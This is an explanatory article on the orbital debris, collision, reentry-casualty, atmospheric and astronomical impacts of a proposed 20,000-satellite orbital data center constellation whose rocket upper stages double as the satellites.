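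Stampede's 20,000 satellites, at 20 tonnes each, would weigh 400,000 tonnes. Everything now in Earth orbit, including the International Space Station and dead rocket stages, weighs roughly 16,000 tonnes, so Stampede would multiply the total by about 26.

### How long a dead satellite stays up

Since 2022 the FCC has required satellites to leave low orbit within five years of finishing their work. The previous limit was 25 years. Thin air eventually brings down anything at these heights, at a rate that depends on the area a satellite presents to it:

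deceleration = ½ × air density × speed² × drag coefficient × area ÷ mass

At 850 kilometers, a cubic kilometer of space holds only about 8 milligrams of gas, but the satellite still experiences drag because it has large wings and moves at 7.4 kilometers per second. The table gives estimates of how long a dead 20-tonne satellite would take to fall, assuming 6,400 square meters of wings and average solar activity.

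| Height at failure | Wings face-on | Tumbling | Wings edge-on | Wings never opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 km | 2 years | 3 years | 15 years | 80 years |
| 850 km | 10 years | 20 years | 100 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 km | 40 years | 75 years | 400 years | 2,000 years |

An active Sun swells the upper atmosphere and could shorten these times several-fold, while a quiet Sun would lengthen them. Wings flying edge-on still cause about a tenth of the drag they cause face-on, because gas molecules also move sideways and some hit the wings.

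The satellite could meet the five-year rule by drag alone only near the bottom of its permitted range. At 850 kilometers it needs working thrusters. If 1% of 4,000 satellites a year failed there and tumbled for 20 years, the number of dead satellites in orbit would level off at about 800. Together they would weigh 16,000 tonnes, as much as everything in orbit now.

The worst case in the table is a stage whose wings never open. Cowboy Space could avoid most of that risk by unfolding the wings at about 500 kilometers and climbing only after everything works. A stage that failed there with its wings closed would fall out of orbit within about four years, and one with open wings within months. The drawback would be a slow climb on electric thrusters, during which the wings would cause heavy drag if they turned the wrong way.

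### Collisions

At an altitude of around 850 kilometers, objects wider than 10 centimeters cross each square kilometer of space roughly 15 times a year. A tumbling satellite would expose an average of about 3,200 square meters of wing to them, giving it about a 5% chance of being hit each year. Most hits would punch through a wing, because the stage is much smaller and would have only about a 0.2% chance of being hit each year.

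Engineers usually expect a collision to shatter a satellite if it delivers more than 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass. At a typical collision speed of 10 kilometers per second, an object of about 16 kilograms would deliver that much energy to a 20-tonne satellite. Most tracked fragments are lighter, so they would break off pieces without destroying it. A dead satellite or another rocket stage would destroy it and could leave thousands of fragments in an orbit where they last for decades.

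Cowboy Space promises to keep each satellite's collision risk below 1 in 1,000 over its whole time in orbit, and the FCC lets operators count the risk as zero while a satellite can steer out of the way. By the estimate above, a satellite that can't steer would reach the 1 in 1,000 limit in about a week if hits on the wings count, or in six months if only hits on the stage do. Keeping the promise therefore depends almost entirely on the thrusters and controls continuing to work. Flying edge-on reduces drag but doesn't lower the collision risk much, because debris crossing the orbit from the side hits the wings broadside.

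The satellites would also have to avoid one another. If Cowboy Space spread 20,000 satellites over 30 rings, spaced 10 kilometers apart in altitude, each ring would hold about 670 satellites, with 68 kilometers, or nine seconds of flight, between them. Satellites in the same ring approach one another slowly, which makes them manageable, but a dead satellite sinks through every ring below it.

### Bringing the satellite down

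Descending from 850 to 300 kilometers on electric ammonia thrusters would take about 750 kilograms of ammonia, as much as the climb. The satellite could instead stop using its thrusters at 600 kilometers, turn its wings face-on and let drag bring it down in about four months. This would take roughly 340 kilograms of ammonia, but nobody could choose where the remains landed.

To come down in an empty stretch of ocean from a 300-kilometer orbit, the satellite would have to slow by about 74 meters per second within perhaps 20 minutes, which takes 1,200 newtons of thrust. Arcjets like the one the US Air Force tested on ARGOS would produce only about 70 newtons from a full megawatt. A Clydesdale-sized main engine would have far more thrust than necessary, but its liquid oxygen would have boiled away years earlier.

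The satellite would therefore need a third kind of propulsion, such as thrusters that heat ammonia or burn a storable propellant. With heated ammonia, the final push would take another 500 kilograms of propellant. The whole descent would use about 1.2 tonnes, nearly as much as the combined design saves in the worked mass example. A separate satellite would also need most of that propellant, but not the share used to move an empty rocket stage.

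### Emptying the tanks and pipes

Venting the main tanks soon after launch removes the largest explosion risk, so a Stampede satellite that fails later should be less dangerous than an old stage with fuel still inside. The satellite would still hold ammonia, nitrogen and charged batteries. NASA's *Process for Limiting Orbital Debris* (2021) accepts either removing stored energy at the end of a mission or reducing it to a level that cannot break up the spacecraft.

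Controllers can't release the satellite's ammonia early because the satellite needs it to steer and to cool its electronics until the end of its descent. If the satellite loses power before then, they can't release the ammonia at all. Relief valves that open without electricity could keep the tanks from bursting, and a punctured cooling loop would empty itself. Batteries are harder to make safe without working electronics.

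According to New Space Economy, Cowboy Space says it will remove stored energy at the end of each satellite's life and carry no liquid that would persist as droplets. Ammonia meets the second commitment because it evaporates in a vacuum, unlike the liquid-metal coolant that leaked from the nuclear reactors of some Soviet radar satellites in the 1980s. Many droplets of that coolant are still in orbit.

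### What reaches the ground

Steel makes reentry more dangerous. It melts at about 1,400°C, compared with about 660°C for aluminum, so large steel parts can survive the heat. In January 1997, a steel propellant tank of about 250 kilograms from the second stage of a Delta II rocket landed near Georgetown, Texas. Big Iron's tanks would be much larger, and its engine would also have dense metal parts.

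To estimate the danger from a falling piece, engineers add the width of a person to the size of the fragment:

casualty area = (0.6 m + √fragment area)²

A satellite in a near-polar orbit passes over an average of roughly 14 people per square kilometer, oceans included. At that density, the 1 in 10,000 limit allows a total casualty area of about 7 square meters, roughly what three one-square-meter fragments would produce. A tank section 5 meters wide and 6 meters long that came down in one piece would have a casualty area of 37 square meters and about a 1 in 1,900 chance of hitting someone. Breaking it into ten one-square-meter pieces would reduce the risk by only about a third, so the metal has to burn up or fall where nobody lives.

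Thin tanks may well tear apart and burn more completely than this, and Cowboy Space has published no reentry analysis. But if 4,000 such tanks a year reached the ground at random locations, they would cause about two casualties a year. If the company aimed 99% of its satellites at empty ocean, the remaining 40 a year would cause about one casualty every 50 years.

Smaller satellites also pose a measurable risk in large numbers. *Cow-culation* (Lawler, Bannister and Revell, 2026), an April Fools' paper about the danger to New Zealand's cows, cites a serious calculation by Wright and colleagues that 30,000 Starlink reentries would have a 20% chance of causing a human casualty if one fragment survived from each. At the same risk per fragment, 20,000 Stampede satellites that each dropped ten fragments would have about a 75% chance of causing a casualty.

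Targeted reentries would also require clearing areas of sea and airspace about 11 times a day. Satellites and rocket stages now reenter about three times a day, mostly uncontrolled.

### The upper atmosphere

Any part of a reentering satellite that doesn't reach the ground stays in the air for a time as vapor and fine particles. Replacing 4,000 satellites a year would send 80,000 tonnes of hardware into the atmosphere, at least 40 times the amount of human-made material that enters now. Meteoroids bring in perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year.

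The type of metal matters as well as the total. Meteoroids contain a lot of iron, so iron from a steel stage would add to a metal already common in the upper atmosphere, but they contain only about 1% aluminum. If each Stampede satellite had 4 tonnes of aluminum in its radiators, wings and electronics, the constellation would add about 16,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, around 100 times as much as meteoroids do.

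Some chemists worry that aluminum oxide particles could help chlorine destroy ozone. In 2023, US research flights found metals from spacecraft in about a tenth of the larger sulfuric acid particles they sampled in the stratosphere. Nobody has shown how much damage such particles do, and the Secure World Foundation says scientists do not fully understand the effect. A steady increase at Stampede's scale would add large amounts of these particles while their effects remain uncertain.

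### The twilight sky

Each satellite would be slightly wider than the International Space Station, which people easily see without a telescope. The satellites would usually be about twice as far away as the station and therefore fainter, but there could be 20,000 of them. They would form a ring that follows the line between day and night, so an observer directly beneath it at dawn or dusk would have about 3,000 above the horizon at once. Around midnight, many places would see few or none.

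Astronomers look at twilight for asteroids that approach from near the Sun, so those searches would suffer most. The company says it will reduce reflections and work with astronomers, but its application gives no brightness figures. Darkening the satellite would also make it harder to cool, since white paint keeps a radiator from absorbing sunlight.

### What separate satellites would share

Most of these burdens come from putting very large data centers in orbit, whichever rocket carries them. Separate one-megawatt satellites would need the same wings and radiators, so they would be just as hard to hide from telescopes and almost as likely to collide with debris. *Cowboy Space proposes 20,000 satellite orbital data center constellation* reports that Starcloud has asked for 88,000 satellites and Blue Origin for 51,600. The Secure World Foundation (2026) raised the same concerns about both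 companies and SpaceX. The AAS, the main American society of astronomers, filed comments on Starcloud's plan in April.

Replacing each Cowboy Space satellite with four 250-kilowatt satellites would mean tracking and steering 80,000 satellites instead of 20,000. If 1% failed, there would be 800 dead satellites instead of 200. But each would weigh much less and drop less metal on the ground.

Because Big Iron's upper stage becomes the satellite, its tanks, engine and steel structure stay in orbit. At 5.5 tonnes per satellite, they would add 110,000 tonnes to the mass in orbit. An operator that deployed separate satellites and discarded its upper stages would send the same 22,000 tonnes of hardware back into the atmosphere each year, but it could aim each stage at the ocean within hours, while the main engine still had propellant. An operator that recovered its upper stages would leave none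 of that metal in orbit or in the atmosphere.

In return, the combined design leaves no spent stage or release hardware behind in orbit when everything works.
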